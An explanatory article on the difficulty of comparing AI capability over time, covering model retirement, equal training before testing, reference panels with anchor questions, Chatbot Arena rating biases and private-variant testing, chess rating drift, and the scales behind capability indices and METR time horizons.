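These retirements already affect the systems that fix the scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index defines 130 as the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic stopped serving on 28 October 2025. The depreciation study sets its zero at the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI scheduled to end on 23 October 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The old scores remain usable, but a system that nobody serves can't be used to link future benchmarks. Later versions of GPT-4o outlasted the first one, but they are different systems.

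A model that still appears to be available may have been replaced. From 1 December 2026, Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer model, according to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of retirement dates. A tester who missed the notice would record the newer model's score under the old name. Anthropic's service returns an error instead, which is much safer for retesting.

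Settings can disappear too. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from the newest version of its programming interface. A tester can repeat an old run at its original temperature only by using an earlier version of the interface, and only if the old model is still available.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It says it retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in line with their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi notes that the promise would end if the company ceased to exist, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights.

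A developer can keep a retired model's weights without giving testers access to them. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models makes them unavailable to researchers who want to compare them. It hopes to make past models publicly available again but gives no date. The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model on the Claude website, and researchers can request API access. Anthropic does not commit to doing the same for other models.

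OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in its API. It says in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it will give advance notice of removals from the API. Some users want more than notice, and 量子位 reports that in October one proposed that OpenAI release the weights of retired models as an archive, without the training data or methods.

Both companies say restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). As a compromise, a developer could run its stored models on new benchmarks itself. The weights would stay within the company, but everyone else would have to rely on the developer's figures.

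For now, the notice period before a model is retired is the last reliable chance to test it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, which is long enough to run the model on every current benchmark and save its answers. Graders can mark those answers again under later rules, but they can't run the model on benchmarks released after its retirement.

### As it was then, or at its best now?

In 2024 people may have used an old model with a short prompt and no tools, whereas a current test might let it run programs and take 250 turns. A tester who has the model's weights can run it both ways. In cricket the equivalents are only thought experiments. Berry and colleagues imagine moving a player unchanged into another season, and Eck imagines him growing up there.

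The two runs answer different questions. Say an old model scores 40% in its original set-up and 55% with modern tools, and a new model scores 75% with the same tools. The whole gain is 1.50 logits, of which 0.61 comes from giving the old model better tools and 0.90 from replacing the model. A comparison of the two published scores, 40% and 75%, would credit all of it to the new model. (The split could come out differently if the tester changed the model first and the tools second, because a system built around tools may do badly without them.)

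*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that the question format can determine whether newer models have a lead over older ones. MMLU normally lists four options and asks for a letter. In the "cloze" format, the tester instead checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models in the study beat older ones by about 7 points in the usual format, after allowing for the computation used in training. In the cloze format, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

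The team also did the reverse with HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions), which normally use the cloze format. The newer models had no clear lead on either in that format, but they had a large one once the team rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Memorised answers probably don't explain this, since the questions were the same in both formats. The newer models seem to have become better at multiple choice, without necessarily knowing more.

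### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for practice at a type of test, as distinct from contamination, which is training on the test's own questions. Developers may add exam-style exercises to the training data, or choose the mixture of data that gives the best benchmark scores. Outsiders rarely know how much of this each developer has done, so the team gives every model the same practice before testing it.

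They used 56 open-weight base models, which are models that have learned to predict text but have had no later training to follow instructions. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and the team divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Larger training runs produce better models, so the team compared the groups at equal computation with this equation:

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*

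*C* is the computation used in training, *r* is the score from guessing, and *c* is the level of log *C* below which models do no better than guessing. *N* is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test.

Then they trained all 56 models on the same exercises. For MMLU, these were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, they were about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some of them had started at the level of guessing. After this training, θ was small and statistically insignificant on both tests.

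The preparation also changed how the models ranked. They moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, where one moved by 21, and by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU. Models trained after November 2023 had raised the best score available for a given amount of computation, but equal preparation reduced that improvement to about a sixth of its original size.

To check that practice could produce such a gap, the researchers took only the older models and trained one copy of each on the exercises. The trained copies outscored the untrained ones by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. When both sets of copies received further training, the difference disappeared.

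But this doesn't mean that AI made no progress between those years, because the equation holds computation constant and newer systems often use far more. The data also end in 2024, before the first reasoning models, and include none of the large closed systems. The experiment does show that linking systems through GSM8K in those years would have counted a lot of extra practice as general ability.

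Whether to remove the effect of practice depends on the skill. Choosing between four letters is of little use outside exams, so equal preparation on MMLU probably makes the comparison fairer. The case is less clear for GSM8K, because a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may really be better at mathematics, and people who used the newer model as released got the benefit.

### Do the rankings agree better after equal training?

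Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested the same remedy on many more benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained 61 open-weight models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which made 1,464 trained models. On average, two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before this training and about 88% after it. (The study gives these as Kendall correlations of 0.52 and 0.76.) Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

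The preparation also raised the most variation between models that a single weighted sum of their scores could capture, from 70% to 86%. Some of the apparent variety in what models are good at may therefore come from unequal practice, which would favour a scale with one number. The evidence covers only models of at most 14 billion parameters and mostly multiple-choice tests. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks with anomalies during training, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models, which may have raised the agreement.

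Predicting new text was a surprisingly good test of base models. The team measured how well each model predicted documents from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. The base models had not yet been trained for any benchmark, but their ranking on this measure matched their benchmark rankings after such training on about 89% of pairs. The measure worked much less well for instruction-tuned models.

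Many benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute can change a model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained the same small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

Their own method needs only one question with a known answer. First they reward the model for answering that question correctly, which teaches it the format. Then the model answers each benchmark question several times, and they reward its most common answer, without using the answer key. When they trained on half of a test and scored models on the other half, the results were almost the same, so the gains do not seem to come from memorising particular questions.

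They gave the same preparation to a 2024 mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason. In the published results, the 7-billion-parameter versions beat the original by 27 points on average. After the shared preparation, the gap almost disappeared. Some of the 27 points may also come from differences in how each team ran its tests. One version, trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept a lead, so familiarity with the task doesn't explain every later improvement.

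These experiments show a large gain for an old model from a later training method. They don't measure what later tools alone would add, such as web search or better software for running agents. The method also won't work on a model that gets nearly every question wrong, because it will mostly reward the model's mistakes.

Equal training changes the old model's weights, so the resulting score measures what the model could have become. It also requires access to the weights or a developer who lets outsiders train the model, and Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers make this difficult. Ideally, a published comparison would give three scores for an old model: one in its original set-up, one with current tools, and one after equal training.

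### A permanent panel

Testers can keep copies of open-weight models permanently, so these models can be tested again even after their developers withdraw them. A workable system could use them to link results from different years, just as players with long careers link different eras in cricket.

1. Choose several dozen open-weight models of different strengths, families and release dates, and store the weights together with the software that runs them.
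2. Run the whole panel on every new benchmark and on every new scoring version.
3. Include a core of private anchor questions, and hold their estimated difficulties fixed.
4. Run each closed system on the anchors and the current tests at its release, and once more before its retirement.
5. Add stronger open-weight models regularly, and have them answer the old anchors too.

Suppose four panel members have capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and score 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% on a new benchmark. Those scores fit a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2. A new closed system that scores 90% has a capability of 4.2, although it has never taken an older test. If the tester later changes the grader, they can rerun the panel on the benchmark and fit a new difficulty and slope.

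The tester can run the panel on its own computers, which keeps the private questions secret. Only closed systems require sending the questions to someone else's servers.

### Fixed parameter calibration

*Growing Pains* holds the anchors fixed using a method called fixed parameter calibration. A set of reference models answers the first benchmark, and the method uses their answers to estimate each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. It then groups similar questions and keeps the most typical one from each group as an anchor. When another benchmark is added, the method makes those estimates for the new questions and leaves the old anchors' estimates unchanged. A new model answers only the anchors, and the method uses those answers to predict its score on the full tests.

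The usual alternative is to re-estimate everything whenever a benchmark is added, which changes the values of old systems and takes more computation each time. In experiments on more than 400 models, fixing the anchors was about as accurate as re-estimating. With 100 anchors per dataset, predictions differed from the full score by two to three points, and the error stayed low as more datasets were added.

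The next table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Anchors per dataset | Plain average of random questions | Fixed parameter calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The statistical model helps most when there are few anchors. With 200 anchors, a random sample is nearly as good for ranking, but it can't put results from different benchmarks on one scale. Picking only the questions that separate models most sharply made the predictions much worse, because the anchors covered too small a part of the test.

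A panel also needs enough members. On the leaderboard benchmarks, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100, but 25 were enough for the subjects within MMLU. A panel used to estimate only one difficulty and one slope for a whole benchmark could probably be smaller, although an accurate link still takes about 32 systems given the Rosetta Stone model's typical errors.

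Fixed anchors cause trouble if their real difficulty changes, for instance after a leak. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) fixes less. It estimates each period separately and then converts the results to a common scale:

reference ability = *A* × ability in that period + *B*

The anchor questions determine *A* and *B*, and they need to be stable only as a group, so one can become easier if others become harder. This suits language models, whose results on single questions can vary widely between versions. However, a leak that made all the anchors easier would still look like progress.

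A new AI judge can also make the conversion fail if it ranks the answers differently. Zhang and Yang propose checking about 200 verdicts on anchor answers before relying on a new judge. The check tests first for a loss of resolution, then for ranking changes beyond those that appear when the same judge scores twice, and only then for a shift in severity.

### What the panel cannot cover

Cost could limit the panel to cheaper tests. FrontierMath Erdős allows $300 for each of its 68 problems, so a full run could cost $20,400 per model and $510,000 for a panel of 25 models.

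The panel may also be biased. If open-weight developers do train harder for public benchmarks, the panel will do worse than expected on a new private benchmark. That benchmark will then seem more difficult than it is, and any closed system that does well on it will be overrated. Private anchors reduce this bias if they are used from the start.

The panel is least useful at the frontier, where the best closed systems are stronger than any open-weight model. If every panel member scores zero on a new benchmark, those scores set only a lower limit on the benchmark's difficulty. A closed system that scores 50% on it has a capability equal to that difficulty, so the panel's scores set only a lower limit on the system's capability too.

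*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) has the same difficulty with its own panel. It keeps a question as an anchor only if at least one panel model succeeds on 20% to 80% of attempts, and it acknowledges that the anchors are poor at locating models outside the panel's range. For such a model, it generates new questions that the model gets right about half the time. But the panel can help place those questions on the scale only if some of its models can answer them.

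An easier test would help if the closed system and the strongest panel members all scored in its middle range. Without such a test, the tester has to wait for an open-weight model that can solve some of the hard questions. Until then, the results show that the closed system is ahead of the whole panel, but not by how much.

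## Would it be better to rank systems only against each other?

A panel of older models can't show how good a new system is on a test that all of them fail. One alternative is to compare the leading systems directly with each other. A head-to-head contest has no maximum score, so it can still separate the two best systems, provided each sometimes wins.

### From votes to ratings

The best-known contest of this kind is Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in April 2023. Its operator, later named LMArena, is now called Arena. A visitor types any request, two models answer, and the visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons instead of marks because it is hard to get so many people to mark to one standard.

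The Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. On the scale that Arena uses,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

A system rated 1,300 should beat one rated 1,200 in 64% of battles, because 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.64. This formula is the simple benchmark equation with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty. One logit equals 174 points. Only the gaps between ratings have meaning, as on the benchmark scales.

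Chess uses the same formula in its Elo ratings, but updates them after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

If K is 20 and the player rated 1,200 wins, that player gains 20 × (1 − 0.36), or about 13 points, and the opponent loses 13. Elo gives recent games the most weight, which suits people because they improve and decline. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once, so it suits models that never change. Chatbot Arena began with Elo and switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better estimates.

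For a model that wins about half of *n* battles, the standard error of the rating is roughly 347/√*n* points. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, according to its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. With 1,000 votes, the 95% interval is about 22 points either way. To rank a model, Chiang and colleagues therefore count the models whose whole interval lies above its own and add one, which produces many ties.

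Such a contest is closer to cricket than a fixed test is. Its difficulty depends on the opponents, the voters and their requests, all of which change. Models that stay on the site while others come and go link the periods, as players with long careers do in cricket. Arena has an advantage over cricket because both models in a battle face the same request and the same voter. If requests become harder for every model alike, the change cancels out, but a change that favours some models over others does not.

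### Retired models and new requests

The requests have changed a lot. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that the share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. (Several of the team work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

Suppose model M beats model R on 40% of English requests and 70% of requests in other languages. When 24% of requests are in other languages, M wins 47% of the time and rates about 20 points below R. When that share rises to 44%, M wins 53% of the time and rates about 22 points above R. If the site retires M before the share rises, M stays below R on the leaderboard, although it would now win most battles against R.

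Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. They also simulated 2,000 battles between four models whose strengths depended on the task. When they retired one model halfway through, just as the mix of tasks shifted, the final ranking changed.

Arena now publishes a list of retired models and gives less weight to pairings that occur often. It says this weighting keeps its scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. The weighting corrects for unequal numbers of battles, but retired models still get no votes on today's requests. Retiring many models can also leave old and new ones with no chain of shared opponents between them, which makes the score gap between the two groups arbitrary.

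### Stricter voters

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for changes in the voters. They analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. The share also rose within individual voters over time, and newcomers were stricter from their first vote.

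The choice between the two answers was steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The share fell in 2023, when there were few votes, and it could have changed for individual pairs even while the average stayed flat. Still, this is good evidence that comparisons are less affected by a change in standards than marks are.

Still, more "both are bad" votes bring ratings closer together, because Chen and colleagues count each one as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger of two models always gets two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If votes that pick a winner fall from 70% of the total to 56%, roughly the size of the drop in those months, the gap between the models' ratings shrinks from 83 points to 66. The models' order hardly changes, since ratings that left out all the ties had a correlation of 0.999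 with the main ones.

A year effect like cricket's can remove most of the drift in the "both are bad" votes. For each of 18 models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly changes from battles that did not involve that model, then subtracted those changes. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### New rules

Arena also changes how it collects and counts votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 it strengthened its filter for repeated copies of very common requests, which discards about 10% of votes. Its main ratings adjust for an answer's style, since voters may prefer a long or neatly formatted answer whatever its content. In August 2025 Arena dropped this adjustment for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

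A larger change came in May 2026. Arena had been turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles, and it started to count those votes. The new requests were longer and harder, and included more programming. Voters in these battles also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the equation:

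log odds that A wins = rating of A − rating of B + effect of position + effect of company

The cricket model handles playing at home or away this way. The extra terms remove the two biases but not the effect of harder requests, which may favour newer models. Arena also planned to add votes from the previous two months, so older scores could change too.

### Private testing

The most bitter dispute is over tests that the public never saw. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private models from Meta on the site in March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4. A developer could test many variants and publish only the best score. Even if all the variants were equally good, that score would overstate their quality, because the highest score is usually a lucky one.

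To show this, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, picking the best of 20 variants adds about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper lists the gain as 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, an amount the team chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that the real bias is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

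LMArena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. The highest of 50 scores is typically 2.25 standard errors too high, and the standard error at 3,000 votes is 5 or 6 points, depending on the number of ties, so the top score would be 11 to 14 points too high. At 1,000 votes, the best of 27 variants would gain about 20 points. New votes after release gradually remove this bias.

If the variants really differ, most of the gain is permanent, because the developer has found the one that voters like best. LMArena sees that as a benefit of testing. But a variant that voters like may not be better in other ways. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference.

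Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on data from the site. When they raised the share of that data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a rival rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. Its MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, so the result does not show how much the model would gain with human voters. It does suggest that a developer can improve a model on requests like Arena's without making it more capable in general.

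Arena still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and limit the number of variants. But since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model receives enough votes after its release.

### What chess players argue about

Chess has had this kind of rating for decades, and its players still disagree about whether a given number means the same as it used to. Ratings can drift as people join and leave, because in the simplest Elo system points only pass from one player to another. If someone joins with 1,200 points, improves and retires with 1,500, the remaining players have 300 fewer points between them, and their average rating falls without any loss of skill. A player who retires with fewer points than they started with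 has the opposite effect.

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) tried to avoid this by grading moves instead of results. They used a strong chess program to evaluate the available moves in each position and a statistical model to measure how well players chose among them, then matched that measure to Elo ratings. If ratings had become inflated, a player rated 2,500 today would choose worse moves than a player with the same rating decades ago. They found little or no such decline.

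The argument continued after that. Haworth, Biswas and Regan, in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, list the absence of inflation among several surprising findings that need more investigation. *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, a post on the chess site Lichess, argues that ratings above 2,000 have deflated in the past decade. Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, still asks whether players are really getting stronger.

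Grading moves favours players who steer the game into simple positions, where they make fewer mistakes. It also favours modern players, who can memorise good opening moves with the help of the same sort of program that grades them. This second problem resembles contamination in AI benchmarks.

The method also needs a referee far stronger than the players. Chess programs are strong enough for chess, and proof checkers nearly are for mathematics, but most requests on Arena have no such referee. Where one exists, grading every system's work by the same standard amounts to running a benchmark again.

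### Measuring the lead over contemporaries

The other way to rank systems against each other is by how far each stood above its contemporaries. Bradman's lead over his peers can be measured by dividing his batting average by theirs. But a ratio makes no sense on a capability scale with an arbitrary zero, so a system's lead has to be measured as a difference in scores.

A table of capabilities index scores from Epoch AI gives 125.7 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 150.0 for GPT-5. It also lists 29 other systems from 2023 and 35 from 2025, counting each at its best effort setting. The leads below, in index points, come from those scores.

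| Contemporaries | GPT-4's lead | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all other systems listed for that year | 20.1 | 12.6 |
| The same, without models known to have 14 billion parameters or fewer | 13.0 | 12.6 |
| Best system from another developer | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Best other system from any developer | 3.5 | 3.8 |

GPT-4 looks by far the more dominant of the two on the first line, but nearly all of the difference disappears without the 17 small open-weight models among the 29 other systems from 2023. The last line reverses the order, because GPT-4's closest rival there is its own June version. A margin of 0.3 points is too small to mean anything, but the reversal shows how much the result depends on which contemporaries are included.

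Dividing each system's lead over the average by the spread of the field also changes the result. GPT-4 was 2.3 standard deviations above the average of the other 2023 systems, and GPT-5 was 2.5 above the average for 2025, so GPT-5 stood out slightly more by this measure.

The ranking also depends on the period chosen. A batter's contemporaries may play alongside him for fifteen years, whereas Claude 3 Opus, at 126.7, narrowly overtook GPT-4 after 50 weeks. If "contemporary" means released within a year on either side, GPT-4 did not lead its contemporaries. Anyone publishing such a ranking should therefore fix the list of rivals and the period before looking at the results.

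Full House Modeling can't adjust these leads because AI systems do not come from a talent pool of known size. Yan and colleagues assume that people's talents are independent draws from the same distribution every year. But developers design AI systems, often by modifying earlier ones, and their methods improve from year to year.

Counting models would not solve the problem, because Meta's 27 private variants would enlarge the pool by 27 without adding a new competitor. Counting developers, researchers or computing power would each give a different correction, and none of these counts would make the systems independent draws from a fixed distribution.

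A system's lead over its contemporaries is still a reasonable measure of how much it stood out in its time, but not of its capability. Mistral Small 3, the lowest-rated 2025 system in Epoch AI's table, scored 23 points below GPT-5, but its score of 126.7 is a point above GPT-4's.

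## Can the scale say how much better one system is than another?

Measuring a lead in index points assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Ranking the systems assumes much less, because it uses only their order.

Differences between batters in the cricket model are easy to interpret because Boys and Philipson express ability in runs. The 8.3-run gap between Steve Smith and Kane Williamson is worth as much to a team as 8.3 extra runs from a weaker batter. Ratios are meaningful too, so one can say Donald Bradman would score 41% more than Smith.

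AI capability has no such unit. In *General capability*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure gives a good vertical axis for a graph of AI progress. On a good axis, each step up would be the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better. Scores can rank pupils by ability as long as score and ability tend to rise together, but the relationship has to be almost exact for differences in score to show how much better one pupil is than another.

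### Stretching the scale without changing the order

In the Rosetta Stone model, a system with capability *C* has odds of success of e^*C* and odds of failure of e^−*C* on a test with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Either could replace *C* as the scale. The capabilities below come from a version of the model that includes data from before 2023.

| | Capability | Odds of success | Odds of failure |
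|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (a later version) | 1.01 | 2.75 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4 | 1.62 | 5.05 | 0.198 |
| GPT-5 | 2.61 | 13.60 | 0.074 |
| Improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 0.166 |
| Improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 0.99 | 8.5 | 0.124 |

All three columns rank the systems in the same order. But the second improvement is 1.6 times as large as the first when measured in capability, 3.7 times as large in odds of success, and three-quarters as large in odds of failure.

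Benchmark scores can't show which column has the right spacing. If *c* = e^*C* and *d* = e^*D*, the model's equation becomes

score = *c*^α / (*c*^α + *d*^α)

This predicts the same scores as before. Any other function that always increases would also work, provided the analyst applies it to the difficulties too and rewrites the curve to match.

Ho and colleagues mention that many people were less impressed by GPT-5 than by GPT-4, although their scale makes GPT-5 the bigger improvement. They suggest that the many releases between the two made the change less noticeable, or that the sparse early data skewed the model's estimates. Lewis's simpler explanation is that there was never any reason to expect distances on the scale to match people's impressions, which instead match the odds of failure.

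The closest AI equivalent of expected runs is the expected score on a named test, which stays the same however we stretch the scale. Epoch AI explains its index using expected scores on GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. The size of the gap between two systems then depends on the test. GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) and o1 are nearly 12 index points apart, and the gap is 67 percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME but 9 on FrontierMath.

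The distances come from the S-shaped curve, on which ten points near the top are a larger step than ten in the middle. A straight line fitted the same data equally well, and on it the two steps are equal. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the systems' rank order and most reasonable curves would give a similar overall picture.

A more serious problem is that the model uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark, changing only its position and steepness. If the shape could vary too, the scores would determine little more than the systems' order. Similarly, when researchers link school tests for different ages to follow pupils' progress, some methods show the gaps between pupils widening over the years and others show them shrinking.

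### What the distances are used for

Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier, meaning the best systems at the time of their release, rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Dropping benchmarks at random barely changes the rate, but including data from before 2023 lowers it to 0.42.

If the line continues, the frontier will reach about 4.4 in October 2028. So far the forecast has been slightly low. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was 16 points above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, or about 0.67 units. The trend predicted 0.60.

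Some conclusions need equal spacing and others don't.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | Order |
| One developer is five months behind another | Order and release dates |
| The frontier rises by 0.55 units every year | Equal spacing |
| The frontier will reach 4.4 in October 2028 | A trend that stays straight on this particular scale |
| Progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024 | Equal spacing |

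A developer that reaches in June the level the leader reached in January is five months behind on any version of the scale. Ho and colleagues take a shortcut that relies on the scale's spacing. They divide the spread of the ten best systems in their data, about 0.2 units, by the yearly rate of improvement and conclude that the leading developers are probably a few months apart.

They also estimate how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed for training. Among models built with the same recipe, capability rises by about 0.168 units each time training computation is multiplied by e (about 2.72). Better methods add about 0.297 units a year for the same computation. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

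That calculation assumes the scale is equally spaced, but a more direct one mostly avoids this assumption. The team grouped systems into narrow bands of capability and looked for later systems that reached the same band with less computation. The median reduction was about tenfold a year, but the estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold. Assuming equal spacing lets the team use far more of the data, though the plausible range for their main estimate is still wide, from no reduction to 50-fold.

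Mistakes in the spacing between systems can have large effects. In Zhu's audit, two of three estimates of the fall in AI prices shrank by more than half, while the ranking hardly changed.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit two joined straight lines to the frontier and estimate from the data where they meet. They count it as an acceleration if the second line is more than twice as steep as the first. In the real data, the lines meet in April 2024. The slope is 0.352 units a year before that and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2.

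Ho and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. When all systems doubled their rate of progress and the noise was moderate, the method detected the change within two to three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of cases without one, and this share ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If an acceleration is as likely as not and the method never misses a real one, a detection raises the probability only from 50% to 72%. The researchers recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

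Those false alarms came from noise alone, because the artificial scores followed the same S-shaped curve that the model assumes. Unequal spacing on the scale could cause others. If all distances above the level that the frontier had reached in April 2024 were halved, the acceleration would disappear and every system would keep its rank. It would be a strange coincidence for the spacing to change at that level unless something about the tests changed at about the same time.

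### A unit of human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to supply a unit from outside the scale by using human working time. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A system's time horizon is how long professionals take on tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR put o3's horizon at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

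For each system, METR fits the equation

log odds of success = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

where *t* is the human time in minutes. If *a* is 6 and *b* is 1, the system succeeds on 88% of 16-minute tasks, 50% of 64-minute tasks and 12% of 256-minute tasks, so its horizon is 64 minutes. This is close to the benchmark equation, but people's working time takes the place of an estimated difficulty.

A model's time horizon is an average over varied tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

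Ho and colleagues compared the two scales by fitting a line to about 60% of the systems that had both measures and testing it on the others. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (an R² of 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Their conversion is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

On this formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. It gives GPT-5 about three hours, which is fairly close to METR's figure. Long forecasts are fragile, though, because an error of 0.1 units changes the horizon by 45%. The team's own forecast for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. (Judging by the formula, these weeks have 168 hours, so 17 of them equal about 71 working weeks.)

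### Minutes or doublings?

A two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task, but it is less clear how much more capable a system has to be to complete it.

Lewis points out that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If every minute counted equally, that one update would be a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. Measured in doublings, the increase is 1.3. Lewis finds that each doubling corresponds to solving about 6% more of METR's tasks, so the same history can look steady when plotted in doublings and explosive when plotted in minutes.

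Lewis's explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. That time also depends on who does the task. METR's engineers did some tasks from its code about ten times faster than the contractors it hired, so a "two-hour task" for one group may take another group twelve minutes.

Doublings aren't equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems. They replaced the straight line relating task difficulty to the logarithm of time with a flexible curve, which predicted unseen results better. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

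### Two indices, one possible distortion

METR's trend also seems to speed up in 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. Ho and colleagues see this as consistent with the break in their own data. Lewis argues that both changes could come from how people build tests.

Testers design benchmarks to distinguish between the systems available at the time. In 2024, when developers were turning to reasoning models, testers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems. If those benchmarks favour what the new systems do best, the general scale gives more weight to those strengths, and the new systems appear to rise above the old trend. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values.

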